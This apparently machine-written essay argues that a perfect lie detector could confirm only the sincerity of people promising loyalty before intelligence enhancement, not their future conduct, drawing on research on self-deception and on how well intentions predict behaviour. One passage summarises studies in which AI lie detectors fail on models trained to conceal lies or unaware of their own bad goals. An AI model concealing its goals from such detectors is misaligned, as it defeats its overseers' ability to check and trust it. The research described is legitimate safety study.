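# Why detecting sincerity does not establish future loyalty

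## The proposal to enhance people, and what a lie detector would check

Human intelligence amplification (HIA) means making people considerably more intelligent, either by choosing or editing the genes of embryos or by treating adults. Some people who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to be dangerous favor HIA because they hope that more intelligent people could work out how to make AI safe. The enhanced people would have abilities that nobody around them could match, so everyone else would need some reason to believe that they would not use those abilities for their own ends. One reason might be that they had promised not to, and had passed a lie-detector test while promising. Even a flawless test would show only that they believed what they said. It would not show whether they were right about themselves, or what they would do years later with far more power.

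### Why make people more intelligent

The best-known advocates of enhancing people are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like present methods. They would prefer an AI that reliably wants what its makers meant it to want. Building one is the alignment problem, and in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to the book, they say the problem looks solvable in principle but far beyond today's researchers.

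Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers mainly lack judgment. A present-day researcher's belief that she has solved alignment is weak evidence that she has. They compare her to the alchemists, who could not tell the feeling of having discovered how to make gold from actually knowing how. Unlike an alchemist's mistake, a mistake about superintelligence might not be survivable. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might stop being systematically overconfident and catch themselves rationalizing.

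The obvious alternative to enhancing people is to give the problem to an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve what defeats the best human scientists would already be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They call humans "pre-aligned" because the most intelligent people alive have the same basic social motives as everyone else. Their plan to enhance people also depends on governments first shutting down frontier AI development, since the enhanced researchers would need years or decades. They consider the plan very uncertain and one of several options that deserve funding.

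Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on HIA and writes as tsvibt, makes a broader case for it in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025; "X-risk" is existential risk). Problems that allow only one attempt require good ideas in advance, and ideas come from brainpower. A society with many more brilliant people would also have less reason to gamble on AI for cures and inventions. *HIA and X-risk part 2* describes "strong" enhancement as a gain of something like 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to take an average person to genius. Benson-Tilsen counts wisdom and good judgment as parts of intelligence, but not kindness, agreeableness or conscientiousness. So the procedure does not target the traits one would most want in someone making a promise.

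### Why the enhanced people would need watching

If a researcher can solve alignment when others cannot, they will struggle to check her work. If she succeeds, she will know how to make a superintelligence pursue chosen goals, and she may get to choose those goals. The plan therefore replaces the problem of trusting a machine with that of trusting a few people.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this is a much better problem to have. Enhanced humans would keep ordinary human brain architecture and emotions, and they would need only enough extra intelligence for the task, far less than a mind millions of times larger would have. But Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the ordinary difficulties of delegation matter far more in a group whose job is to create superintelligence, and that people can reasonably worry about a power grab. They expect these difficulties to be tractable if the people start out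 visibly altruistic and charitable, their intelligence rises only slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives. They do not propose lie detection as the safeguard, and they do not specify how slowly intelligence should rise or what the incentives would be.

Enhancing people slowly and within good institutions could help even if the organizers had misjudged someone's character. Slow enhancement gives colleagues time to notice that a person is changing, and a good institution limits what someone with mixed motives can get away with. Visible altruism is a less reliable safeguard, because anyone who badly wants a place in the program has a reason to display it.

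The proposal may also be hard to apply. *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that restricting enhancement to morally good people is largely infeasible and ethically fraught, and assumes open access instead. It also considers reprogenetics, which works on the genes of future children, the most likely route to strong enhancement. An embryo has no record of altruism and cannot make promises, so if enhancement arrives this way, any test of character will come after the person has grown up with the ability.

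Adults can at least be interviewed. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong about enhancement through brain–computer interfaces, suggests choosing people who have spent long careers helping others, are skilled at introspection, and get good reports from close friends and relatives. The post admits that even then one is "still trusting someone to be Good".

Another LessWrong post, *Lie detection is best when it's cheap to cooperate* (2026), recommends lie detection for a related group, the heads of AI companies, who would answer questions about what they plan to do with superintelligence. This could plausibly rule out some of the worst cases, such as a chief executive who is already planning a takeover. But the post also says, about authoritarian regimes screening their security forces, that sincere answers to hypothetical questions poorly predict behavior under extreme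 pressure. A guard who says he would shoot may mean it and then not shoot. People who promise to behave a certain way after enhancement are also answering a hypothetical question, so their sincerity may be a poor guide to what they will do.

### Sincerity, loyalty and the perfect detector

Lying, as usually defined, is saying something one knows to be false, so a person who says something false in good faith is mistaken rather than lying. Sincerity is therefore saying what one believes, including about one's own motives and intentions.

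Loyalty is keeping a commitment to other people's interests when breaking it has become possible and attractive. Someone who has never had an opportunity to break her word may be loyal, but she has not yet shown it. Sincerity is a match between what a person says and what she believes at that moment, whereas loyalty depends on how she acts, often over years and in circumstances that do not exist when she speaks.

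The perfect lie detector is an imagined device that always correctly detects whether a speaker believes what she is saying, and detects nothing else. In the thought experiment, the evaluators have this device, so any doubt they still have cannot come from a faulty test of honesty.

Real instruments fall far short of this. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, asked people to write one true and one false statement about their plans for the next weekend. Their classifier judged 67% of the statements correctly and human judges 46%, where guessing would give 50%. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, pooled results from 3,653 classifiers of this general type and found an accuracy of 74%, with no improvement from large language models.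 Physiological and brain-based methods beat unaided observation, but according to the review *Lie Detection* their success rates remain well below the legal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt". The scoring in the weekend experiment also bears on loyalty, because it counted a statement as true if the writer intended to do the thing, whether or not they later did it. Even a perfect score would therefore have shown only that the classifier could detect intentions.

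Lie detectors for AI do no better on models trained to conceal something. At the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 such models. Three detectors that use a model's internal activity or its answer probabilities scored 81–85% on models following an instruction to lie, but only 50–65% on the 13. A detector that used the models' written reasoning reached 82%, partly because the researchers had used that same reasoning to verify the lies. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that many detectors also fail when a model plays a character with false beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which makes it hard even to measure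 progress.

Suppose engineers fixed all of this. Cooney and colleagues point out that a developer could probably still train a model that has bad goals but is not aware enough of them to report them, even if it were honest. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar on a small scale. A model picks an answer because of a marker beside it, then explains the choice on other grounds. The part of the process that writes the explanation may have no access to the real cause. If so, the model is concealing nothing, and a perfect lie detector would pass it.

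### What Friedman saw

In a blog essay, the economist David Friedman imagines a cheap, reliable lie detector, available to almost everyone, and considers its effects on firms, governments, interrogation and marriage. The device detects whether a speaker believes what he says. A company using it to choose a supplier, for example, would learn whether the supplier believed his claims about the quality of his goods, but not whether those claims were true.

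An enhanced person who promises loyalty is like the supplier who thinks his ball bearings are excellent, except that she is vouching for her own future conduct. People tend to assume that speakers have special authority on what they themselves will do, which is probably why her sincerity is much more reassuring than his.

Friedman also observes that such a device judges "subjective truth", which gives an advantage to people who are good at believing what they want to believe. He thinks this talent could be especially valuable to politicians. He has no data for this argument, but he suggests looking at societies such as the Comanche, who believed that anyone who swore falsely in a particular form would die.

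A lie detector would pass people who sincerely but wrongly expect to stay loyal. They would gain no advantage over honest candidates who are right about themselves, since both groups pass, but the detector would remove their other rivals, the ordinary liars. Every disloyal person left in the pool would then be someone who sincerely expected to be loyal, and a better detector would not find any of them. If the position brings great power, applicants who want it also have a motive to believe they can be trusted with it, and some psychologists think that people deceive themselves because it makes them more persuasive.

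### From one sincere promise to lasting loyalty

Suppose an adult candidate for enhancement tells the selection panel, "I will never use this against you," where "this" means the intelligence she is about to gain and whatever comes with it. The perfect detector confirms that she believes what she said. The panel can conclude from that result that she will stay loyal only if five things are true.

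1. She believes what she says. The detector settles this completely, and it is worth having, because it excludes the candidate who already plans to betray everyone.
2. Her belief about her motives is true. She thinks that she wants people to be safe. Perhaps she does, or perhaps what she mostly wants is to be the person who saves them. Until now the two wishes have led to the same behavior, so she has had no occasion to find out which is stronger.
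3. Her intention lasts and she acts on it. It has to survive for years, alongside other commitments, and it has to survive the point at which keeping the promise becomes costly and breaking it would pay.
4. She has foreseen how the new situation will feel. She makes the promise at a time when she could not do the panel much harm. She has never sat in a meeting where everyone else was slow and, as far as she could tell, about to make a disastrous decision that she could overturn on her own.
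5. She is still the same person in the relevant respects. Enhancement might change what she cares about. It might also change what she takes "against you" to mean, and a woman who seizes control because she has concluded that people will be better off may consider that she has kept her word.

Her belief and motives exist on the day of the test. The other three links depend on what happens afterwards, so a detector of present belief can show only what she predicts about them.

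The argument needs all five links to hold, so small doubts about each one add up. As an invented example, suppose each link has a 90% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. Without a detector, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A perfect detector makes the first link certain for anyone who passes, which raises the chance to 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The gain is about seven percentage points, and it would be larger if candidates lied more often.

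These percentages describe how often the reasoning from sincerity to loyalty holds. The share of candidates who stay loyal could be higher, because a person can be wrong about her motives and still keep her promise if her colleagues are watching or she would be ashamed to break it. In that case, her colleagues' scrutiny or the prospect of shame protects everyone else, and the panel would do better to study those directly.

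The panel could ask her the same question every few months and so catch a change of heart soon after it happened, as long as she still agreed to come. *Lie detection is best when it's cheap to cooperate* notes that tests requiring the subject's presence are easy for the powerful to impose on the weak and very hard for the weak to impose on the powerful, and an enhanced person may by then be the powerful one. The post therefore favors detectors that work remotely, without consent, on recordings of interviews and speeches. These would still work if she refused to attend, but not if she stayed silent. As Hopkins and colleagues remark about AI models, a lie detector scores only assertions, and a great deal can stay hidden without anyone asserting anything false.

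## Believing something false about one's own motives

The candidate who says she wants people to be safe can be wrong about her own motives without lying. She may have no good way of seeing what drives her, or she may prefer to think well of herself and reason accordingly. The panel should care which it is, because an innocent mistake might make her too modest, whereas a mistake that comes from wanting the position will nearly always make her motives seem better than they are.

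### Errors that need no motive

*Telling more than we can know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people often do not observe the causes of their own behavior. When asked why they did something, they think of a cause that would make sense, much as they would in explaining a stranger's behavior, and report it as confidently as if they had observed it. In one demonstration, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were in fact identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet none gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

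Nisbett and Wilson thought that people infer the reasons for their own behavior, mainly because outsiders explain it about as well. When people who had not taken part in an experiment heard it described and guessed what would influence behavior, their guesses resembled the participants' explanations, including the wrong ones. If participants could observe the causes directly, they should have been more accurate than the outsiders. But Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about themselves that others don't, including their plans. So the candidate can probably report accurately that she plans to keep her promise. It is much less clear that she can accurately report why, and her reason matters because it determines what she will do once keeping the promise no longer serves it.

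People can also lose track of what they think about moral questions. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people to fill in a survey of moral opinions on a clipboard. A hidden patch of paper then reversed the wording of two statements, so that someone who had agreed with a principle now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of participants missed at least one of the two changes, and many argued coherently for a view they had rejected a few minutes earlier. This effect is called choice blindness. Some participants may have gone along with the form to avoid embarrassment, and a survey answer is not a lifelong commitment. Still, those who argued in earnest would presumably have passed a lie detector test both when they gave their original answers and when they defended the opposite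 ones.

Ordinary habits of thought produce errors too. *Real self-deception* (Mele, 1997) lists several "cold" biases, which work without any wish to reach a particular answer. People testing a hypothesis look for cases that confirm it, and they remember vivid events better than dull ones. A woman who asks herself whether she is generous will therefore tend to search for times when she was, and will recall a large donation more easily than the many afternoons when she went home although a colleague needed help.

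### Judging that something is true and being disposed to act on it

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), Eric Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely concludes that all races are equally intelligent. In class, though, she is more surprised when a Black student says something clever than when a white student does. Schwitzgebel distinguishes her judgment, what she concludes when she considers the question, from her belief, which he takes to be a broad pattern of acting, feeling and expecting. Her judgment is sincere, but in his view it is not quite right to say either that she believes the races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't.

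On the usual account, an assertion is insincere if the speaker does not believe it. Timothy Chan and Guy Kahane, in *The Trouble with Being Sincere* (2011), argue that this is too simple, because someone can be wrong about what she believes, and it seems harsh to call her insincere when she reports her supposed belief in good faith.

If believing "I will not use this against you" includes being disposed to act accordingly when the time comes, a perfect detector of belief would have to read the candidate's dispositions, which would make it nearly a loyalty detector. Nobody has a clear idea how such a device would work, since the relevant situation has not happened yet. The thought experiment needs only a device that detects what a speaker judges to be true as she says it. Juliet would pass, and so would a candidate who judges that power should stay with the public but has always taken over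 any committee she joined.

### Two accounts of self-deception

Philosophers disagree about almost every aspect of self-deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes it, at a minimum, as acquiring or keeping a false belief despite contrary evidence because of some motive or emotion. The description also allows that the person may behave as if partly aware of the truth.

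The psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011) that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others, a less obvious motive than comfort. Their argument starts from the difficulties of lying. A liar has reason to be nervous, may seem stiff or rehearsed when trying to hide it, and has to keep the truth in mind while inventing something else. *Lies We Tell Ourselves*, in Scientific American, lists these as Trivers's three general signs of lying. Listeners who notice them can refuse to cooperate or punish the liar.

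A speaker who believes her own false claim has nothing to be nervous about and no second story to keep straight, so she shows none of the signs of lying. If others discover that the claim is false, she can also plead an honest mistake and will probably be punished less severely. Over many generations, then, people who could come to believe convenient things about themselves would have done better than people who had to lie, even without understanding why.

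Von Hippel and Trivers emphasize inflated beliefs about one's own qualities, since confident people enjoy social advantages, but their theory also covers motives. Trivers's earlier article *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* lists "false narratives of intention" as a form of self-deception. Yudkowsky has made a related suggestion about revolutionaries who sincerely intend to rule for everyone's good.

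Von Hippel and Trivers argue that one mind can be both the deceiver and the deceived because conscious and unconscious mental processes can operate separately. A person might hold one attitude consciously and another unconsciously, or have a memory that influences her without coming to mind. On this account, she can retain accurate information outside her awareness while consciously believing a more flattering version.

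Mele thinks the comparison with ordinary deception creates needless puzzles. To trick herself as she might trick someone else, a woman would have to believe and disbelieve the same thing at once. She would also have to carry out a plan that ought to fail as soon as she noticed what she was doing. Mele argues that self-deceived people usually do neither. They want something to be true, and the wish affects which evidence they notice, how closely they examine it and what they remember. The resulting belief is false and motivated, but nobody planned it, and the person may never have known better.

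Mele's best illustration is an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a serious breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the claim less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were if anything slightly more convinced. The women may have looked harder for flaws, or read less carefully. Either way, they had not first accepted the article and then talked themselves out of it.

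A candidate for enhancement could go wrong in the same way. She remembers the time she gave up credit for a discovery, and she has a good explanation for the time she didn't. When a friend says that she likes being in charge, she wonders whether the friend is jealous. Each step is defensible, and she ends up sincerely believing that she has no interest in power. She may even be wrong about how honest she is with herself. *Self Deception about Truthfulness* argues that many people in politics are probably wrong about this, because biased reasoning is so common there.

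Much of both accounts could be true, since Mele mainly explains how people come to deceive themselves, while von Hippel and Trivers mainly explain why they have the capacity. They disagree about whether a self-deceived person still knows the truth at some level. They also have different implications for selection interviews. If self-deception exists to persuade others, candidates for powerful positions would be especially at risk of it during an interview, whereas if it only protects people from unpleasant facts, the interview has no special importance.

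### Paying people to be persuasive

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested this with 288 people in a Munich laboratory. Participants had ten minutes to solve 15 visual puzzles from an intelligence test, and the computer compared their scores within anonymous groups of four. Half the participants then learned that they would soon meet four interviewers and would earn 15 euros if a randomly chosen interviewer ranked them in the top two of their group. The other half, the future interviewers, did not know any of this yet. Everyone then privately stated the probability that they were in the top two.

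The experimenters paid participants for accuracy. Each participant stated what known chance of winning three euros she would find exactly as attractive as a bet that paid three euros if she was in the top two. The computer then drew a chance at random and gave her whichever bet her answer implied she preferred. Exaggerating could only hurt her. If she privately thought her chance of being in the top two was 55% but wrote 80%, she might miss a 70% chance of the prize and get a bet she thought had only a 55% chance. The experimenters also stressed in the instructions that no other participant would ever see her answer. Her report was therefore close to what a perfect honesty test would detect.

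Two people in every group of four are in the top two, so the true average is 50%. People who did not know about the interviews put their chances of being in the top two at 57.8% on average, and people about to be interviewed put theirs at 62.0%. So around a third of the interviewees' overconfidence came from learning that they would soon have to impress someone. If the announcement had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty (p = 0.049). In a replication with 400 people, the averages were 54.4% and 60.8%, a gap of about 5 points after allowing for test scores.

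The experiment also tested whether more confident people persuaded interviewers that they ranked higher. Before the interviews, participants saw a colored ball that hinted at their rank but was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people therefore became more confident than others of the same rank purely by luck. Interviewees then told each interviewer, in a single sentence, how likely they thought they were to be in the top two. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewers' estimate by about 0.3 points. Roughly half of this effect came from naming a higher number, and the rest apparently came from saying it more convincingly.

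Schwardmann and van der Weele looked at possible causes of the effect. It was larger among people who thought confidence helps in an interview, but this difference was only marginally statistically significant. They found no sign that the effect came from a dislike of lying, wishful thinking, or wanting to look consistent to the experimenters.

The result has several weaknesses. In the first experiment, the gap in confidence was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after the colored balls had spread people's estimates further apart. In the replication, some interviewees heard about the interview only after stating their beliefs. By the end of the interviews, they were almost as confident as those who had known all along, and they had done no worse. Schwardmann and van der Weele suspect that their confidence caught up as soon as they heard. If so, self-deception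 may take only minutes, but the experiment does not establish that. There is also no direct evidence that the early announcement improved anyone's rating.

It is also unclear what happens when the audience is good at spotting lies. In a third of the original sessions, interviewers took a three-minute tutorial on signs of lying, which made these sessions the part of the experiment most like an interview with a lie detector in the room. Afterward the interviewers seemed not to respond to interviewees' private confidence at all. But the test depended on interviewees whose hint had been wrong, and of the 48 in these sessions, only two had received undeserved good news and five had received undeserved bad news. With so few, the result could easily be due to chance.

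Most interviewees also lied knowingly. The published regressions imply that, on average, they claimed a 74% chance when they privately believed it was 58%. This 16-point exaggeration was several times larger than the 4 or 5 points of self-deception. A perfect detector would have caught the exaggeration but not the self-deception.

### Debaters, essay writers and a coin

Laboratory subjects playing for a few euros have less at stake than a candidate facing a decision that could shape their life. Competitive debaters have more at stake than those subjects, and they practice persuading. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. Organizers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion and give them 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debaters spoke, the researchers paid them to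 judge whether certain facts were true and to predict which side would do better in the parallel debates on the same motion.

Debaters assigned a side by a draw tended to believe the facts that suited it and to think it had the stronger case. Each shift was about a quarter of a standard deviation. There was only weak evidence that the assigned side affected how they divided money between charities. The effects were about a fifth as large as those in earlier laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the opposing arguments and when the prize for accuracy rose from 5 to 50 euros. Experienced and successful debaters were less biased about the facts but not about the strength of their case, and researchers disagree about whether greater intelligence helps. The debaters had argued for their side for a quarter of an hour, whereas a candidate may have spent years building the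 case for herself.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, looked at how people arrive at such beliefs. They gave 600 people a 30-question general-knowledge test online. Half of them first wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and then estimated their own score, with payment for accuracy. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order. Those who wrote the essay first overestimated their scores by 0.82 of a question more than the others did, although both halves had done equally well on the test.

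Before writing the essay or estimating their score, some participants could check their answers to any ten questions. People about to write the essay had got 80% of the answers they checked right, compared with 67% for people about to estimate their score. In the online experiment, most of this difference arose because people who wanted an accurate estimate sought out hard questions, not because the essay writers sought flattering feedback. The essay writers were less interested in finding out where they had gone wrong. In a smaller laboratory version with 100 students, people about to write the essay did pick questions on which they had done better than average. The gap in overconfidence was also larger, although the difference in how highly the two groups rated their own performance was not statistically significant.

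Soldà and colleagues also expected self-deception to be stronger when people had more freedom to choose their evidence, but they did not find this. Their experiment therefore does not support the plausible argument that motives must be easier to get wrong than test scores because the evidence about them is much vaguer.

A less sinister explanation for some of these results is that people who spend time thinking of arguments for one side have more of them in mind afterward, and may be more convinced for that reason alone. In *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, Zhang and Rand (2024) planned an experiment to distinguish this effect from self-deception. They would pay some people to write messages persuading others about a social issue, and others only to summarize the arguments on one side. If summarizing changes people's minds just as much, there is no need to suppose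 that they deceive themselves in order to persuade. Zhang and Rand state their conclusion in the title of the resulting paper, *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* (2025).

Their objection applies to the debaters and the essay writers, who had all prepared a one-sided case before anyone measured their beliefs. It applies less well to the Munich interviewees, who had no arguments to prepare and had only just heard that there would be an interview. Whichever explanation is right, a candidate who has rehearsed her own virtues for an application will believe in them more firmly, so the panel faces much the same risk. The explanation could affect the remedy, though. If one-sided thinking is the cause, it might help to make her argue at length that she should not be trusted.

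Beliefs about scores and debating motions are only loosely comparable to beliefs about motives. The psychologist Daniel Batson studied motives more directly in a series of experiments in the late 1990s on what he called moral hypocrisy, meaning the wish to appear moral without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. Participants assigned one task to themselves and another to a stranger. One task offered a chance of winning prizes and the other was dull. Batson provided a coin and mentioned that most people think flipping it is the fairest method. About half of the participants flipped it. A fair coin should have given them the better task half the time, but close to nine in ten of those who flipped ended up with it. Yet they rated their own conduct as more moral than people who took the better task without flipping rated theirs. When Batson sat participants in front of a mirror,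 to make them compare their behavior with their standards, about half of those who flipped got the better task.

Nobody knows how many of the people who flipped the coin believed their own ratings. Some surely knew that they had cheated and said otherwise, and a lie detector would catch them. Others may have decided after a bad result that they had meant to flip twice, or that heads had really stood for the other person. The samples were small, and the experiment should be repeated with a better measure of private belief. But it shows how easily someone can benefit from a selfish choice and still feel that they were fair.

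### If people are poor lie detectors anyway

The psychologist Aldert Vrij, who studies lie detection, disputes von Hippel and Trivers's premise that people are good at detecting lies. In *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive* (2011), he says that they offer no evidence for it and that the research contradicts it. The best-known review, by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo in 2006, found that people could tell true statements from lies 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If lies are this hard to detect, people would have gained little by believing their own.

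Schwardmann and van der Weele reply that laboratory studies may underestimate people's ability to detect deception, because outside the laboratory the person being deceived is often a spouse who knows the deceiver well or a trained recruiter. They may be right, but familiarity does not always help. Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, asked 73 first-year students in London to predict their own and each other's next grades after a single tutorial. Students who overrated themselves also tended to be overrated by their classmates (r = 0.31 for grades and 0.42 for ranks, controlling for actual performance). Six weeks later the correlations were 0.40 and 0.47, so further tutorials had not been enough for classmates to recognize the overconfidence. The students had not chosen to deceive anyone, and a confident manner might have influenced both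 their own predictions and their classmates'.

Confidence helps more in some areas than in others. According to Scientific American, overconfidence about sport predicted greater popularity over time among teenage boys, but overconfidence about intelligence apparently did not.

If Vrij is right that our ancestors could seldom tell when someone was lying, von Hippel and Trivers's evolutionary account of self-deception is in doubt, and people may be worse at deceiving themselves than it implies. That would help the panel slightly. But the panel has a perfect detector, so the account's weakest premise, that listeners detect lies, is completely true when the panel is listening. Someone making a promise to the panel therefore benefits from believing it.

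Vrij also objects that people who believe their own stories are not lying, so it is wrong to describe self-deception as a way of becoming a better liar. He is right about the word "lying", but this does not help the panel.

### Looking for traces

A better instrument might detect self-deception if it left some mark. Von Hippel and Trivers's account gives some reason to hope it does, since it allows accurate information to survive outside consciousness. *Self-deception Beyond Speculation* (Moldoveanu and Visu-Petra, 2025), a review of the field, describes a 1979 experiment in which Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim looked for such a mark. Participants listened to recordings of voices, including their own, while the experimenters measured the electrical response of their skin. Sometimes a participant said that a voice was not hers, but her skin reacted as if she had recognized it. Gur and Sackeim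 concluded that she held two contradictory beliefs. Critics replied that a skin reaction is not a belief and might only mean that the voice sounded familiar.

A recent experiment at the University of Turin has a similar problem. For *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not*, Giulia Romano Cappi and colleagues had 32 volunteers solve puzzles and then try to convince a supposed expert in lie detection that they had done very well. Dolan (2026) reports in *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self-deception* that the volunteers sweated most after computer feedback that they had done badly, least after feedback that they had done well, and an amount in between after vague feedback. The researchers regard the in-between response as a sign of self-deception. But the volunteers with vague feedback did not know whether their claim was true, so their response may be a sign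 of ordinary doubt, which someone who has completely convinced herself would not have.

Behavior may reveal self-deception better than sweat does. Amos Tversky and George Quattrone had people hold their hands in painfully cold water, then told them that exercise would change their tolerance for cold in a way that showed whether their hearts were healthy. After exercising, most people's tolerance shifted toward the result they had been told meant a healthy heart, but most denied having tried to shift it. The experimenters could detect the self-deception because they had measured each person's tolerance beforehand. Nobody has measured how the candidate behaves with great power before she claims to know how she would use it.

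Psychologists also use questionnaires that invite people to make improbably flattering claims, such as never regretting a decision. A high score can come from someone who is trying to impress or from someone who believes the claims, and a perfect lie detector would make the questionnaires more useful by separating the two. The panel might then worry about a candidate because she had sincerely denied a failing that everyone has. However, Moldoveanu and Visu-Petra describe the experimental evidence on self-deception as thin overall, and they point out that researchers still disagree about whether these questionnaires measure a lasting trait or just a way of answering questions. Average scores also differ between cultures.

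If Mele is right, there may often be no hidden true belief to find, because a biased search through one's memories leaves only a false one. The only way to discover the error would be to compare what the candidate believes about herself with the evidence, and people who have worked with her may be better able to do that than she is.

### What a strict test does to the pool of candidates

Suppose that 100 people apply for enhancement (the numbers are invented). Eighty are steadfast: they promise loyalty sincerely and will keep the promise. Ten are liars who already plan to break it. Ten are self-deceived and promise just as sincerely as the steadfast, but will break the promise when they have the power to. The perfect detector removes only the ten liars. Ninety people pass, and ten of them will betray the panel, so the chance of betrayal by a randomly chosen candidate falls from 20% to about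 11%.

More generally, if a fraction *l* of the applicants are liars and a fraction *s* are self-deceived, the test reduces the risk from *l* + *s* to *s*/(1 − *l*). If 1% of applicants were liars rather than 10%, and 10% were still self-deceived, the risk would fall only from 11% to 10.1%. No experiment has come close to measuring *s*. The Munich results concern a small average shift in beliefs about a puzzle test, which can't sensibly be converted into a percentage of people who are wrong about their own loyalty.

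The calculation assumes that the test doesn't change who applies or their frame of mind, but it might. Schwardmann and van der Weele suggest that screening people for private information could lead them to deceive themselves, and could start an "arms race" between detection and deception. Suppose that three of the ten liars know about the detector months ahead and talk themselves into believing the promise. Then 93 people pass, 13 of them will break their word, and the risk is 14%, which is still lower than with no test. Such self-deception would probably be difficult for someone who plans a betrayal in detail, but it may be easy for someone whose plans were always vague.

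The panel must also choose among the people who pass. If self-deceived candidates are more confident and the panel finds confidence attractive, those candidates will get more than their share of the places. If each were twice as likely to be chosen as a steadfast candidate, they would take about two places in ten, and the risk would return to 20%. The effect in Munich was far smaller, where 5 extra points of confidence would have raised an interviewer's estimate by only a point or two.

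A strict test might also turn away some of the best candidates. The promise was "I will never use this against you." A careful candidate may think she would very probably keep it, but that she can't be sure because she has never had such power. She does not quite believe "never", so a perfect detector may fail her. If twenty of the eighty steadfast candidates are like this, only seventy people pass, and ten of those, or about 14%, are self-deceived. The panel could avoid this problem by asking for a probability instead of a vow, but then the careful candidate might say 90% and the self-deceived one 99%, both sincerely, and a panel that preferred the higher number would choose the self-deceived one.

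## How well intentions predict what people do

Suppose now that the candidate correctly believes that she intends never to use her intelligence against anyone. The panel still needs that intention to last and to govern what she does. For about fifty years, psychologists have studied whether people do what they intend, mostly by asking them whether they intend to exercise, eat well or attend a medical screening, and later checking whether they did. They call the difference between intentions and actions the intention–behavior gap.

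### Measuring the gap

In a typical study, people rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agree that they intend to exercise a certain amount over the next month. After the month, the researchers find out how much each person exercised and calculate the correlation (r) between the ratings and the exercise. An r of 1 would mean the ratings predicted exercise exactly, and an r of 0 would mean they were useless for predicting it. For values in between, multiplying r by how far a person's intention is above average predicts how far their behavior will be above average, with both measured in standard deviations. For example, suppose r is 0.42 and someone's intention is one standard deviation above average, which is stronger than about 84% of people's. The best guess is that they will exercise 0.42 standard deviations more than average, which is more than only about 66% of people.

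Squaring r gives the share of the variance that intentions explain, which is how much of the difference in people's behavior goes along with differences in their intentions. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) reports that intentions explain 18–23% of the variance across a broad range of behavior, and that correlational studies find an r of 0.40 to 0.48. A later review, *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025), puts the average at 0.42 across 465 studies. For exercise, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) combines 92 studies with 47,548 participants and finds an r of 0.41. The individual studies range from 0.04 among 252 adults in China to 0.77 among 133 teenagers in Singapore, so we cannot assume that 0.41 holds for other groups, let alone for other kinds of behavior.

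Most of these studies rely on people's own accounts of what they did, which makes intentions look more reliable than they are. According to Conner and Norman's 2022 review, intention and people's sense of control together explained 26% of the variance in self-reported exercise, but only 12% in objectively measured exercise.

A correlation covers people at every level of intention, from firm refusal to firm resolve, but everyone who passes the panel's test is firmly resolved. It would be more useful for the panel to know how many people with the strongest intentions carry them out. Conner and Norman's reanalysis of a study of almost 1,000 adults provides this figure for exercise. Of the people who gave their intention the top rating of 7, 51% said a month later that they had done the recommended amount in all four weeks. So did 33% of those who chose 6 and none of those who chose 1 or 2. This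 was a strict standard, since one bad week counted as failure, but a promise never to do something is also broken by a single lapse.

Nearly all of the gap between intention and action comes from people who intend to act and then don't. In figures that the psychologist Paschal Sheeran compiled, 54% of people who intended to exercise didn't, while only 3% of those who didn't intend to exercise did.

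### Why experiments find smaller effects

The 2022 review also covers experiments that tried to change people's intentions, and their effects on behavior were only 0.08 to 0.18. Part of this difference is real, because habit may account for both the intention and the behavior, as when someone who runs every week says she intends to run next month and then does. Across 239 studies that controlled for past behavior, Conner and Norman found a correlation between intention and behavior of only 0.22. To isolate the effect of intentions, researchers have to strengthen them in randomly chosen people and see whether those people then behave differently from everyone else.

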